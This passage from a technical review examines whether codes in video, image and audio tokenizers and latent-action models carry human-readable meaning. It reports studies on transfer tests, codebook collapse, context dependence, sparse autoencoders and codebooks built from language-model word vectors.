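The model clearly relies on the latent actions. But the test can't show that a latent action means the same movement in both clips, because the loss compares the prediction with the target clip's real future. If the donor's arm moved left and the target's arm moved right, perfectly transferring the leftward movement would also increase the loss. This may be why latent actions from the same task did slightly worse than zeros, since two attempts at one task can involve different movements at any given moment.

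*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) compares discrete and continuous latent actions in a transfer test. On Kinetics, a collection of videos of human activities, the error of the discrete version rose by only 3% after transfer, from 0.32 to 0.33. The error of a continuous version that could carry more information rose by 30%, from 0.19 to 0.24. The discrete version lost less accuracy in transfer but was less accurate both before and after. A latent action that recorded no movement would lose no accuracy in transfer, so a small loss is weak evidence that codes have stable meanings.

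When the researchers in the same study applied a walking movement to a scene with two people, only the person nearest to the original walker's place in the picture began to move. They conclude that the model learned movements relative to the camera, which can even transfer between different kinds of object. Such a latent action is closer to "things in this part of the picture move left" than to "a person walks".

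Latent actions can also contain information about which robot they came from. *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) reports that a classifier could tell two robots apart with 100% accuracy from every type of latent action tested. The latent actions could still have a shared meaning across robots. The classifier was also right 77.9% of the time when given only the true movements of the robots' hands, probably because the robots move slightly differently. The tested types also differed in how well they transferred between robots, even though the classifier was perfect on all of them.

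### Does a discrete code always mean the same movement?

*Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging example with discrete tokens. Its system describes the change over one second with four tokens from a codebook of 16 codes, and uses a second codebook for the background. Training uses outlines of the hand or robot arm to determine which changes belong in the action tokens. In the examples shown in the paper, human hands and robot arms making the same movement receive the same codes.

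The paper doesn't report how often this happens. Its numerical test instead compares two robots, using the internal vectors of a model trained to predict the codes. It measures how closely the arrangement of the codes relative to one another matches between the robots, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.914, compared with 0.866 for an earlier system, UniVLA.

High scores are expected here for two reasons. Before comparing the robots, the researchers removed the vector directions that a classifier could use to tell them apart. The model also has to output the same code number for both robots, which could make its internal vectors similar even if the code covered different movements. A direct test would be to label the movements in both sets of videos and count how often each code occurred with each label.

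Discrete codes contain information about movement. Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear probe could recover a robot's recorded actions from the latent actions of two discrete systems, UniVLA and Moto. They ran the probe on the codebook vectors and on the continuous vectors from before quantisation. The table gives the probe's error (lower is better).

| Input to the probe | RoboCasa | RoboTwin | RoboDojo |
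|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the average action) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| UniVLA, codes | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| UniVLA, before quantisation | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Moto, codes | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Moto, before quantisation | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Quantisation discards some of the information in every case, though Moto's codes keep most of it on RoboTwin. Xiang and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence of how much a codebook discards. In it, a discrete model identified human actions with 23% accuracy and their continuous model with 71%. They describe the discrete model as a version of their own, but its reconstruction scores are identical to those they report for LAPA, an earlier system. The accuracy gap may therefore be due to other differences between the models.

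Liu and colleagues also trained a probe on robots working at tidy tables and tested it on the same tasks with clutter and changed lighting. With Moto's continuous vectors, the probe's error was 2.71, far higher than guessing the average action would normally give. The vectors evidently changed with the appearance of the scene. They didn't repeat this test with Moto's codes, but each code is the codebook entry nearest to such a vector, so it could easily change too.

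How well tokens capture movement also depends on the type of movement. *Do Motion Tokenizers for Co-Speech Gesture Generation Encode Gesture Semantics?* (2026) tested two tokenizers that encode the movements of a speaker's skeleton, using 778 meaningful gestures from TED talks. Probes could easily recover the geometry of a gesture and which hand made it, but did poorly on the shape of the hand, the category of movement and what the speaker meant to convey. The probes used pooled tokens, so a model that processed the tokens in order might recover more.

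The strongest evidence against fixed meanings comes from *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026). Jadhav trained Moto's tokenizer twice from different random starting points and ran both versions on the same 1,280 robot clips. Moto represents each change between frames with eight tokens from a codebook of 128 codes, which gives 10,240 tokens to compare. Jadhav compared the versions using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings of the same items match, regardless of how the groups are numbered. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The two versions scored 0.001, even though both reconstructed the frames well.

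If each code stood for a movement that people recognise, such as "gripper closes", two good versions should agree on many of the groups. But one run was shorter than the other and switched to different hardware partway through. The eight token positions may also differ in role between versions, so that the third token in one encodes the same thing as the fifth in the other. Jadhav cautions that the full sets of eight tokens could still carry related information.

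A second result avoids these problems because it involves only one trained tokenizer. Running Moto's released tokenizer with less precise arithmetic changed 74% of the codes it assigned to identical frames, although a person watching the clip would see the same movement each time. The same test changed only 2% of an untrained tokenizer's codes. Many of the trained encoder's outputs must lie so close to the boundary between two codes that a tiny rounding error changes which one is chosen.

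Jadhav then tried to influence which movements share a code, using brain recordings from a monkey as it drew shapes. An extra loss encouraged the tokenizer to use similar codes for shapes that produced similar activity in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movement. On five shapes left out of this training, the similarities between codes correlated with those in the brain at 0.52, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 for ordinary tokenizers. However, the reconstruction error was 76% higher, and each version was trained only once. A stroke's starting direction matched the brain recordings even better, at 0.65, so the new codes may group strokes by that direction rather than by the shape a person would name.

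## Why do learned tokens so often lack a readable meaning?

A typical tokenizer learns to rebuild its input, and it can do that well with codes that nobody could name. Suppose, for example, that a picture patch has only two properties, its brightness (from 0 to 10) and the animal it shows (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog). Four patches have the values (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the codebook has room for two codes.

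The two codes could stand for dark patches, at (0, 0.5), and bright patches, at (10, 0.5). Each patch's brightness is then exact and its animal value is off by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. If the codes instead stand for cats, at (5, 0), and dogs, at (5, 1), the animal value is exact but the brightness is off by 5, a squared error of 25. Training minimises the error, so the codes end up representing brightness and don't distinguish cats from dogs.

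A larger codebook helps, but it still doesn't produce a single code for dogs. With three codes, the error is lowest when only one brightness group is split by animal. For example, bright cats and bright dogs may get separate codes while dark cats and dark dogs still share one. With four codes, the error is zero and each code consistently represents one animal at one brightness, but dogs are divided between a dark code and a bright code.

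The result also depends on how the loss weighs the two properties. The cat and dog codes would give the lower loss if a squared error in the animal value counted more than 100 times as much as one in brightness. Real tokenizers quantise an encoder's output instead of raw properties, and the encoder can stretch or shrink each property first. But if it shrank brightness too far, the decoder couldn't restore it and the reconstruction error would rise.

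### Detail against meaning

*Rethinking the Objectives of Vector-Quantized Tokenizers for Image Synthesis*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, is an early study of what happens when designers change those weights. VQGAN's perceptual loss takes its features from several layers of an image classifier. Shallow layers mostly capture colour and fine texture, and deep ones capture more of what the picture shows. Gu and colleagues split the loss in two:

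L = α L_sem + (1 − α) L_low.

L_low is the usual loss, which uses both shallow and deep layers. L_sem uses only the last convolutional layer and the classifier's scores for each class. As α rose, the reconstructions improved until α reached 0.4 and then got worse, but the pictures that a transformer generated from the codes kept improving.

To see why, Gu and colleagues gave a transformer the correct earlier tokens of a picture and decoded its best guess for each next one. With α at 0, the guesses captured little more than rough colours. With α at 1, they captured textures and overall structure. In a separate experiment, the researchers added attention layers to make the decoder more powerful. Reconstruction FID improved from 3.45 to 2.90, but generation FID got worse with all four transformers tested, in one case from 16.97 to 17.42. They attribute this to the stronger decoder encouraging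 the codebook to store more fine variation, which makes the codes harder to predict.

The SeQ-GAN tokenizer therefore trains in two phases. The encoder and codebook learn with the semantic loss, then stay fixed while the decoder learns to restore the detail. This improved the FID score of the generated pictures, but FID measures only image quality, not whether a person could name any of the codes. FID also relies on features from an image classifier, so it may favour a tokenizer trained on such features.

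*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* gives newer evidence that the best codes for rebuilding a picture aren't the best for generating one. Its method, RecaP, keeps the tokenizer unchanged but chooses codes by balancing reconstruction error against the number of bits the prior needs to predict them. After 100 rounds of training on these codes, a generator had an FID of 5.77, better than the 6.90 with the usual nearest codes. The gain was smaller when measured against pictures outside the training set. Giving predictability more weight made the tokens easier to predict but the generated pictures worse, so predictability alone isn't enough.

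Tokens that carry more meaning also seem to change how the prior works. *Heptapod* (2025) compares two transformers that generate images, one trained on VQ-VAE tokens and the other on tokens made by clustering the features of DINO, a network that learns about images without labels. In the examples shown, the transformer trained on VQ-VAE tokens draws mainly on the patches next to the one it is predicting, while the one trained on DINO tokens also draws on distant patches with related content.

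### Many vocabularies fit the same data

Reconstruction error doesn't favor codes that match human concepts if other codes reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose an image patch is equally likely to show a dark cat, a bright cat, a dark dog or a bright dog, and a tokenizer describes it with two yes-or-no codes. One code could record whether the animal is bright and the other whether it is a dog. But the tokenizer could replace the brightness code with one that means "either a dark cat or a bright dog". Together with the dog code, this still identifies which of the four the patch shows. In both pairs, the two codes are statistically independent and need the same number of bits, so the data give no reason to prefer the readable pair.

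Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this for continuous variables. Suppose that independent sources z₁, z₂ and so on generate the data. There are then infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every source. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, for example, so are

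u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

A model built on u can generate the same data as one built on z, but changing u₁ alone changes both sources. A learning method can't determine from the data alone which version is the original. Hsu and colleagues give this problem, known as non-identifiability, as their reason for building extra structure into a quantiser.

Under the theorem, readable representations are still possible, but they require something besides the data, such as labels or a design that happens to suit how the world is organised. To test whether existing designs were good enough, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of mostly artificial images with known sources, such as an object's shape, size and position. They used six methods meant to give each source its own part of the representation, with six settings per method and 50 random starting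 points per setting.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the sources. The method and its setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. The researchers also couldn't find the good models without labels, because neither reconstruction error nor the other scores that can be computed from the data alone were reliable guides. When they took the setting that scored best on one dataset and measure and used it with a different dataset and measure, it matched or beat a random choice only 55% of the time. All of these models used continuous numbers instead of a codebook, but a VQ tokenizer's loss doesn't identify the human sources either.

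Some of this freedom remains even after the codebook is fixed. In RecaP, two searches for the codes that best rebuild the same image gave equally accurate results that shared only 55% of their tokens.

### The effect of a token depends on its neighbours

Nearest-code lookup treats each position separately, but the decoder combines them all. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* describes the consequence with an approximation. If q is the list of all the chosen code vectors, the reconstruction loss near the encoder's output is roughly

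ℓ(q) ≈ constant + ½ (q − t)ᵀ H (q − t),

where t is the ideal input to the decoder and the matrix H measures the decoder's sensitivity. Some entries of H link two different positions. If these were all zero, each token would make its own separate contribution to the loss. When they aren't, the effect of changing one token depends on the codes elsewhere.

In a test with 504 photographs and LlamaGen's tokenizer, a search for better tokens changed 64% of them. Patches that kept their original token still accounted for 32% of the total reduction in squared error, so the same token in the same place produced different pixels when its neighbours changed.

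The encoder has the corresponding problem. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, cut 0.2-second slices from speech recordings, encoded each slice by itself and compared its tokens with those for the same stretch of the full recording. The sound is identical and only the surrounding audio differs. The table shows how many tokens stayed the same in four codecs with eight codebooks each.

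| Codec | First three codebooks | All eight codebooks |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 61% | 40% |
| DAC | 48% | 39% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 27% | 15% |
| FunCodec | 16% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues report that listeners can hardly tell the two decoded versions apart. The test may exaggerate how much context matters in ordinary use, because such a short slice has an artificial beginning and end. A different code also doesn't have to mean a different sound, since the two codes could be synonyms. That may be how SpeechTokenizer's first codebook can match phonemes well even though the codec's tokens are so unstable. The different codes Mimi uses for one phoneme in different words could also be synonyms.

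Some context dependence can be removed without making compression much worse. The researchers trained a codec with an extra loss that pulls the encoder's output for a slice of audio towards its output for the same stretch of the full recording. The loss also discourages changes in response to inaudible shifts in phase. In this codec, 71% of all tokens, and 89% of those in the first three codebooks, stayed the same when a slice was encoded on its own. Its sound quality was close to FunCodec's at the same bitrate. Having the encoder process each frame separately would have removed context completely, but it would have made compression less efficient and the sound worse.

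### Patches and time windows cut across concepts

A grid tokenizer divides every picture in the same places. With patches 16 pixels wide, a dog's eye 8 pixels wide might fall inside one patch, or be split between two if the dog stood slightly further to the left. A code for "eye" would have to cover the whole eye, each possible part of it and whatever else is in the patch. *Subobject-level Image Tokenization* (2024) compares square patches to cutting text into runs of a fixed number of letters, which ignores where words begin and end. A model given segments that follow the shapes in an image learned faster and was better at counting objects and recognising their material and shape. But the model answered questions about simple computer-made scenes rather than generating images, so this is only indirect evidence about generators.

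*Find the Fungible* (2026) gives an example of how mixing affects a model that answers questions about photographs. Merging the patches of several people into one token did not change the model's answer about them, but including a snowboard in the same token changed the answer to "White".

Speech tokenizers similarly cut audio into segments of time. Mimi's 80-millisecond tokens are about as long as the average phoneme in the two sentences that Saloev and colleagues studied (82 and 74 milliseconds). But phoneme lengths had a standard deviation of about 48 milliseconds in both sentences, so many phonemes are much shorter or longer than a token.

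Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Dynamic-Rate Speech Codec Boundaries*, tested whether a codec with variable-length tokens gives better results when its tokens follow phonemes or syllables. They compared these tokens with the same number of equally long tokens by running a speech recogniser on the speech rebuilt from each.

| Where the tokens begin | Word errors, 8.1 tokens per second | Word errors, 4.5 tokens per second |
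|---|---|---|
| At equal intervals | 6.5% | 17.6% |
| At each phoneme | 7.1% | – |
| At each syllable | – | 13.9% |
| Wherever an algorithm finds the least loss (CodecSlime) | 5.1% | 11.3% |

Grouping frames by phoneme made the speech harder to recognise, but grouping by syllable made it easier. Wang and colleagues suggest that phonemes did badly because the sound can change a lot within a phoneme and neighbouring phonemes run into each other. CodecSlime, which ignores linguistic units and groups frames to lose as little information as possible, did better than both. Better-placed boundaries can therefore bring tokens closer to syllables, but a codec that aims only at good reconstruction would still depart from them. The test used English speech and features from a speech recogniser, and other features might favour different boundaries.

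### Unused codes, surplus codes and retraining

A longer list of codes doesn't necessarily capture more concepts, because standard training often leaves some of the codes unused. This failure is known as codebook collapse, and *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) still describes it as a longstanding problem that can be especially severe in large codebooks.

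*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) traces collapse to changes in the encoder during training. At each step, the tokenizer encodes a small batch of images, adjusts the encoder and updates only the codes that the batch used. The adjustment also changes the encoder's output for every other image. Suppose code 7 was the nearest code for patches of grass, but the latest batches contained no grass. By the time grass appears again, the encoder's output for it may be closer to code 12 than to code 7. Code 7 then receives no update, falls further behind the encoder and may never be used again. Larger batches reduce the problem because more codes are updated at each step.

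*Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000*, by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, shows that enlarging the codebook can achieve little. The table gives the share of codes used for ImageNet's training pictures and the approximate number of codes this implies.

| Tokenizer | 16,384 codes | 50,000 codes | 100,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 3.4% (560) | 1.1% (550) | 0.5% (500) |
| VQGAN-FC | 11.2% (1,800) | 3.6% (1,800) | 1.9% (1,900) |
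| VQGAN-EMA | 83.2% (13,600) | 40.2% (20,100) | 24.2% (24,200) |
| VQGAN-LC | 99.9% (16,400) | 99.9% (50,000) | 99.9% (99,900) |

The plain VQGAN uses about 500 codes, no matter how many it has. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so that is too few for each class to have its own code, even if training aimed for that. VQGAN-FC looks codes up in a space with fewer dimensions, and VQGAN-EMA moves each code towards a running average of the outputs assigned to it.

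Zhu and colleagues' VQGAN-LC avoids collapse by moving all its codes together. It starts with 100,000 cluster centres computed from the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. These centres stay fixed, and training adjusts only a layer that maps the whole set into the tokenizer's space. Its reconstructions improved as the codebook grew, with FID falling from 3.01 to 2.62. Lu and colleagues get nearly all their codes used by also pulling unselected codes towards the current encoder output, with a pull that weakens with distance.

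Filling the codebook also makes tokens harder to interpret, because it spreads common concepts over many codes. If a tokenizer uses all of its 16,384 codes equally often and sky covers 5% of all patches, sky must be spread over at least 819 codes. With 262,144 codes, the size of the largest codebooks tested in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, it must be spread over at least 13,107. Concept-to-code purity would then be very low even if each of these codes occurred only on sky.

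Many of the extra codes are probably near-synonyms. *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction* (2025) reports that replacing VQGAN's codes with others close to them in the codebook leaves the decoded picture almost unchanged. *REAR* (2025) finds that a wrong token does less damage if its vector is close to that of the right one. A person might be able to name a group of such codes but not each one, as with neighbouring shades on a paint chart.

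Any names given to the codes would apply to only one trained tokenizer, so someone would probably have to label them again after retraining. If collapse depends on which patches appear while the encoder is still changing, another training run may keep different codes. The surviving codes may also divide the data differently, as they did in the two versions of Moto's tokenizer that Jadhav compared.

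### Meaning in the network that processes the tokens

A generator can work with concepts even if its individual tokens have no readable meaning. Single letters don't stand for things either, yet people get meaning from sequences of them. The concepts may appear only inside the transformer that processes the tokens, where each position has a continuous vector that depends on its context.

Such a vector usually mixes many properties. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called features. If x is the transformer's vector, the version used in Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, computes

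h = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), z = the k largest values of h, x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the top-k step then zeroes all but the k largest. Training adjusts the matrices so that x̂ is close to x. The result resembles a codebook, but quantisation picks one entry per position, while here 32 or 100 features can be active at once, each with its own strength. A vector could have one feature for a harpsichord and another for the style of the piece. The objective is still reconstruction, so nothing guarantees that people can name the features. Limiting how many can be active only makes it more likely that each one captures something reusable.

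Singh and colleagues applied the method to two sizes of MusicGen, a transformer that generates music as codec tokens that each cover about 20 milliseconds. They trained sparse autoencoders on five layers of each model and kept the features that were active in 1% to 25% of music clips. This left 4,697 features, half of them from a single autoencoder on an early layer of the larger model.

Some features correspond to familiar categories, such as Taiko drums, Baroque harpsichord, hardstyle techno or rock guitar solos. Others have clear examples but no standard name, such as wavering, bell-like sounds or a single instrument holding a single note. These are selected examples, though separate autoencoders sometimes found nearly the same feature in the same layer, including one for distorted rock.

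The researchers labelled features in bulk using tags from audio classifiers and descriptions from Gemini, a model that can process audio. Eighty people listened to clips for a feature and chose the best of the proposed labels. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' tags and 3.19 for Gemini's descriptions. These ratings suggest many of the labels are reasonable, but they don't show that another person could use a label to recognise new clips with the same feature.

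They also tested whether the features could control the output, by adding a feature's direction to the transformer's vectors while it generated music from the prompt "Simple melody". According to a model that compares sounds, the result moved closer to the feature's typical clips in 268 of 1,071 tests (25%). This is weak evidence of control for most of the features, because any improvement counted and even a random change would sometimes bring the music closer.

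In a listening test, ten people heard a typical clip for a feature and had to pick its match from an unchanged piece, one changed in a random direction and one changed with the feature. They picked the piece changed with the feature in 66 of 100 trials and each of the other two in 17. Some features therefore control something people can hear, but the test used only the 50 features that had responded best.

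Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to look for properties inside the tokenizer. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained them on the vectors of EnCodec and WavTokenizer and linked the resulting features to pitch, loudness and timbre. If these links hold up, a codec's vectors may contain readable properties even when its code numbers don't.

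*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest figures for readable visual tokens, but those tokens are continuous. The paper covers 15 systems in which an image encoder passes a vector for each patch to a language model that answers questions or writes captions. These systems have no codebook and don't generate images.

The method runs about three million picture captions through the language model and stores the vectors that model computes for the words. It then finds the five stored vectors most similar to the one for a given image patch. A patch of a clock tower might match the word "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 judged that at least one of the five words fitted for 68% of the visual tokens, averaged over all models and layers. Two older methods, which compare visual tokens with the language model's fixed input or output vectors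 for words, reached 32% and 24%.

The criterion is generous because only one of the five words has to fit, and that word may refer to something elsewhere in the picture. But the same judge rejected most of the older methods' words, and it agreed substantially with human judgements on 1,020 cases.

The gap between the methods suggests that visual tokens resemble words in context more than dictionary entries. Even before the language model had processed them, they were often closest to word vectors from its middle layers, which reflect the rest of the sentence. A codebook entry is more like a dictionary entry, since its vector is the same wherever it appears. Discrete tokens might also become readable once a transformer has processed them in context, but Krojer and colleagues didn't test any. They also didn't establish whether the words they found affect what the language model writes about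 the picture.

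## Does building the codebook from words make tokens readable?

A designer can give every code a name by filling the codebook with words from a language model. A program can then print a picture's tokens as text, but the text may not describe the picture. In the systems built so far, the words clearly fit the picture only where CLIP, a network that matches images with text, helped to choose them. The tokens that hold most of the visual detail have words only slightly more relevant to the picture than arbitrary ones.

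A token's word can fail to describe the patches it is used for. Suppose the codebook has "dog" at (1, 0) and "gravel" at (0, 1), and the encoder's output for a patch of gravel is (0.9, 0.2). The quantiser picks "dog", the nearer vector. If the decoder learns to produce gravel for "dog" and fur for "gravel", the reconstruction loss is as low as it would be with the words matched correctly. Keeping the word vectors fixed only slightly limits such mismatches. Words with similar vectors will tend to go to similar patches, but the loss doesn't determine which group of words goes with which group of patches.

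### Frozen vocabularies

The strictest approach uses a language model's word vectors as the codebook and never changes them. Liu, Yan and Abbeel (2023) tried this in *Language Quantized AutoEncoders*, without any pictures paired with text. Their tokenizer, LQAE, uses the word vectors of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The encoder turns a picture into 256 vectors, and the quantiser replaces each with the nearest word. LQAE then hides about half of the words, RoBERTa fills the gaps, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from RoBERTa's output. The researchers hoped that RoBERTa would work best with sequences that resemble real text, which would push the encoder towards producing them.

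The results don't read like text. The words for one photograph include "Trinidad", "Chrysler", "Juventus" and several repetitions of "Jarrett". Liu and colleagues warn that a picture of a dog might be encoded as text about rivers, because many different pairings of words and pictures would give an equally low loss.

GPT-3.5 could still make some use of these words. After seeing the tokens of five labelled pictures from each of two classes, it classified a new picture correctly 70% of the time. When the researchers instead assigned RoBERTa's words to the codes of an ordinary VQ-VAE, average accuracy across several versions of the test was 3%, compared with 54% for LQAE. They conclude that LQAE's text has a structure that the language model can use. But random guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so at 3% GPT-3.5 can hardly have been answering with either label. Part of the gap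 may therefore come from how often the model answered in the required format.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *SPAE*, kept the frozen vocabulary but used CLIP to connect it with pictures. One version of their tokenizer has a codebook of about 65,000 words and word fragments from PaLM 2, a Google language model. For each training picture, CLIP measures the similarity between the picture and every word. The words above a threshold form a pool, and an extra loss pulls the encoder's output z towards a word c drawn at random from that pool:

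L = −log [ exp(−‖z − e(c)‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖z − e(k)‖²) ],

where e(k) is the vector of word k. The tokens form a pyramid of six layers, with one token in the first layer, then 4, 16, 64, 256 and 256. The threshold falls from layer to layer, and the sixth layer has no such loss, so the deeper layers are freer to choose words that help with appearance.

SPAE's method of combining layers also weakens the link between word and content. Where a position has several words, the decoder receives the average of their vectors. In a one-dimensional example, if the encoder's output is 0.6 and the first word lies at 1.0, the quantiser selects a second word near 0.2, which brings the average to 0.6. The second word corrects the error left by the first, much as a later code does in RVQ, so any word near 0.2 would work, whether or not it describes the content.

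The table shows the CLIP score and accuracy as more layers are used. The CLIP score is the average similarity between the words and the picture. Accuracy is the share of new pictures that PaLM 2 classified correctly when given one example from each of five classes.

| Layers used | Tokens | CLIP score | Accuracy | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.188 | 52.0% | – |
| 2 | 5 | 0.187 | 64.2% | – |
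| 3 | 21 | 0.182 | 65.1% | – |
| 4 | 85 | 0.171 | 58.5% | – |
| 5 | 341 | 0.160 | 46.3% | 9.5 |
| 6 | 597 | 0.158 | 35.7% | 4.4 |

The words become less relevant as the picture becomes sharper. The top token has a CLIP score of 0.188. The score for the full set of 597 tokens is closer to 0.146, the score of a version with a frozen vocabulary but no CLIP loss, which uses words only to reconstruct the image. Accuracy also falls in the deeper layers, although the length of the prompts may be part of the reason.

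Freezing the vocabulary did not by itself improve accuracy. With 256 tokens in a single layer, PaLM 2 scored 19.6% with a learned codebook and 19.5% with frozen words, both about chance. Adding the CLIP loss raised accuracy to 46.2%. Capturing meaning still conflicts sharply with preserving detail. When Yu and colleagues removed the perceptual loss, the full pyramid's CLIP score rose from 0.158 to 0.199, but its reconstruction FID worsened from 4.4 to 40.5.

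Some of SPAE's tokens are easy to read. For a picture of an espresso machine, they include "presso", "stove", "pouring", "brew" and "koffie", the Dutch word for coffee. "Thermo" appears in the top-left region, where the thermometer is. For a picture of a parrot, a single concept recurs across the tokens. The tokens also occasionally include slang and words with inappropriate connotations for the subject, so a readable label can mislead or offend.

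*Beyond Text* (Zhu, Wei and Lu, 2024) uses separate codebooks for the two jobs. Its V2L Tokenizer describes the whole picture with "global" tokens and each patch with a "local" token. To build the global codebook, Zhu, Wei and Lu used the language model LLaMA 2 to extend each of its 32,000 words and fragments into phrases of two and three items. They then kept the five entries that CLIP rated most similar to each training picture, which left 11,908 words and phrases. A new picture receives the 5 or 21 entries whose CLIP vectors are closest to its own.

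Global tokens are in effect a list of tags. CLIP stays fixed, so training on image reconstruction can't shift the words away from their meanings. With five tokens, their CLIP score was 0.258, compared with 0.187 for SPAE, but this comparison is nearly circular because CLIP also picked the words. Classification with LLaMA 2 gives better evidence. Single vocabulary items include fragments of words, which often mean little on their own, and adding phrases raised average accuracy from 68% to 84%.

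The readable global tokens do little to rebuild the picture. The 256 local tokens alone gave a reconstruction FID of 3.4. Adding 21 global tokens improved it to 2.9, while pixel-level accuracy fell slightly. The local tokens, which hold most of the picture, are word fragments chosen for reconstruction, and Zhu and colleagues report CLIP scores only for the global tokens.

The local codes also reconstructed images better when the codebook's vectors were further from the language model's own. The FID was 9.5 with LLaMA 2's word vectors, 4.6 with CLIP's vectors for the same words, and 3.4 when a trained layer adjusted the CLIP vectors.

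### Codes derived from word vectors

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision as a Dialect*, use such an adjustment for the whole codebook. Their tokenizer, TA-Tok, takes the vectors of 65,536 words and fragments from the language model Qwen2.5 and computes

C = EW.

Each row of E is a fixed word vector, and the matching row of C is the code made from it. Training changes only the matrix W, which has 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns, or about 2.4 million numbers. A freely learned codebook the size of C would have 100 million. Training can't move the code for "dog" without moving every other code by the same rule, so the codes keep much of the vocabulary's structure.

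The codebook's structure alone doesn't ensure that pictures of dogs get the code for "dog". The tokenizer trains on 200 million uncaptioned pictures, learning to reproduce the features of SigLIP2, an image encoder trained to match images with text. Those features probably group pictures by content, but no term in the loss compares a picture with the words its codes come from.

Tar, the language model built on TA-Tok, receives the codes as 65,536 new numbered symbols added to its vocabulary, not as words. Han and colleagues use the rows of C as the symbols' starting vectors, then train the whole language model, which can move those vectors further from the original words. They report no test of whether the words behind the codes describe the pictures.

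Tar still performs well. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 61.3 on a test of questions about photographs, close to the 62.0 of Janus-Pro, which interprets pictures with continuous vectors. It followed prompts slightly better than Janus-Pro when generating pictures, scoring 0.84 to 0.80 on the GenEval test. Tar reconstructs pictures less faithfully than ordinary tokenizers do, because a separate generative model produces the pixels from the tokens. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the tokenizer loses fine detail, such as writing in a picture.

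It is unclear how much of this success comes from the words. In a smaller experiment, the word-derived codebook scored 61.0 on the questions about photographs, and a codebook with random starting values scored 59.4. The two were almost equal at generation. But the random codebook had half as many codes and only 16 numbers per code instead of 1,536, and a random codebook with 1,536 numbers per code failed to train. Another experiment kept the same tokenizer and changed only the language model's starting vectors for the codes. Using C instead of random vectors raised the combined score for interpreting pictures from 91.1 to 92.9 and the generation score from 69.6 to 70.6. Even that small gain may come from information about which codes are similar, which any trained codebook could provide.

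Word vectors can also be used for reasons unrelated to readability, such as to try to prevent codebook collapse. *Codebook Transfer with Part-of-Speech for Vector-Quantized Image Modeling* (2024) uses the relationships between words for this purpose. It builds a vision-related codebook from a language model's codebook and parts of speech.

A code in V2Flow, the tokenizer that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V2Flow*, introduced, no longer corresponds to a single word. The encoder gives each token a weight αₖ for every word in a language model's vocabulary, using the Gumbel-Softmax method, and adds up the word vectors eₖ in those proportions:

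v = Σₖ αₖ eₖ.

The quantiser then replaces v with the nearest of 16,384 learned codes. Each code is a running average of the mixtures assigned to it.

Listing the words with the largest weights wouldn't give a unique reading of such a code, because many different mixtures can produce the same vector when the vocabulary has more words than dimensions. For example, if three words lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, an equal mixture of the first and third has the same vector as the second word alone.

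V2Flow reconstructs pictures well. With 256 tokens for a picture 256 pixels wide, it reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.4 decibels (higher is better), compared with 21.4 for TiTok with the same number of tokens. Without classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the tokens on the decoded picture, V2Flow also scored 21.4, so the advantage may come more from the decoder than from the vocabulary. The paper shows selected pictures generated from text with LLaMA 2 but reports no scores for them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the tokenizer's expressive power mainly to how tokens interact and occur together, which is a reason not to expect much from reading them one at a time.

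### Learned codebooks trained with captions

Another approach uses captions to guide the training of an ordinary codebook. *LG-VQ* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds three losses to a tokenizer such as VQGAN. A transformer first combines a picture's codes into context-aware vectors. One loss makes the summary vector for the whole picture similar to CLIP's vector for its caption and dissimilar to those for other captions. Another trains a network to restore hidden caption words from the codes and the remaining words.

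The third loss tries to give the codes the same relationships as words. For each word in the caption, the method finds the position whose context vector is most similar to the word and takes the code at that position. If words i and j lead to codes with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

L = Σᵢⱼ (cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ))²,

where w stands for a word's vector. It is small when two codes are as similar to each other as the two words are.

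In one picture of a bird, the method paired "wings" and "chest" with codes 33 and 232. The similarity was 0.49 between the words and 0.46 between the codes. Across all the test pictures of birds, the average squared difference between the two similarities was 0.035, compared with 0.637 for VQGAN. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned codes reflect the semantic relationships between words.

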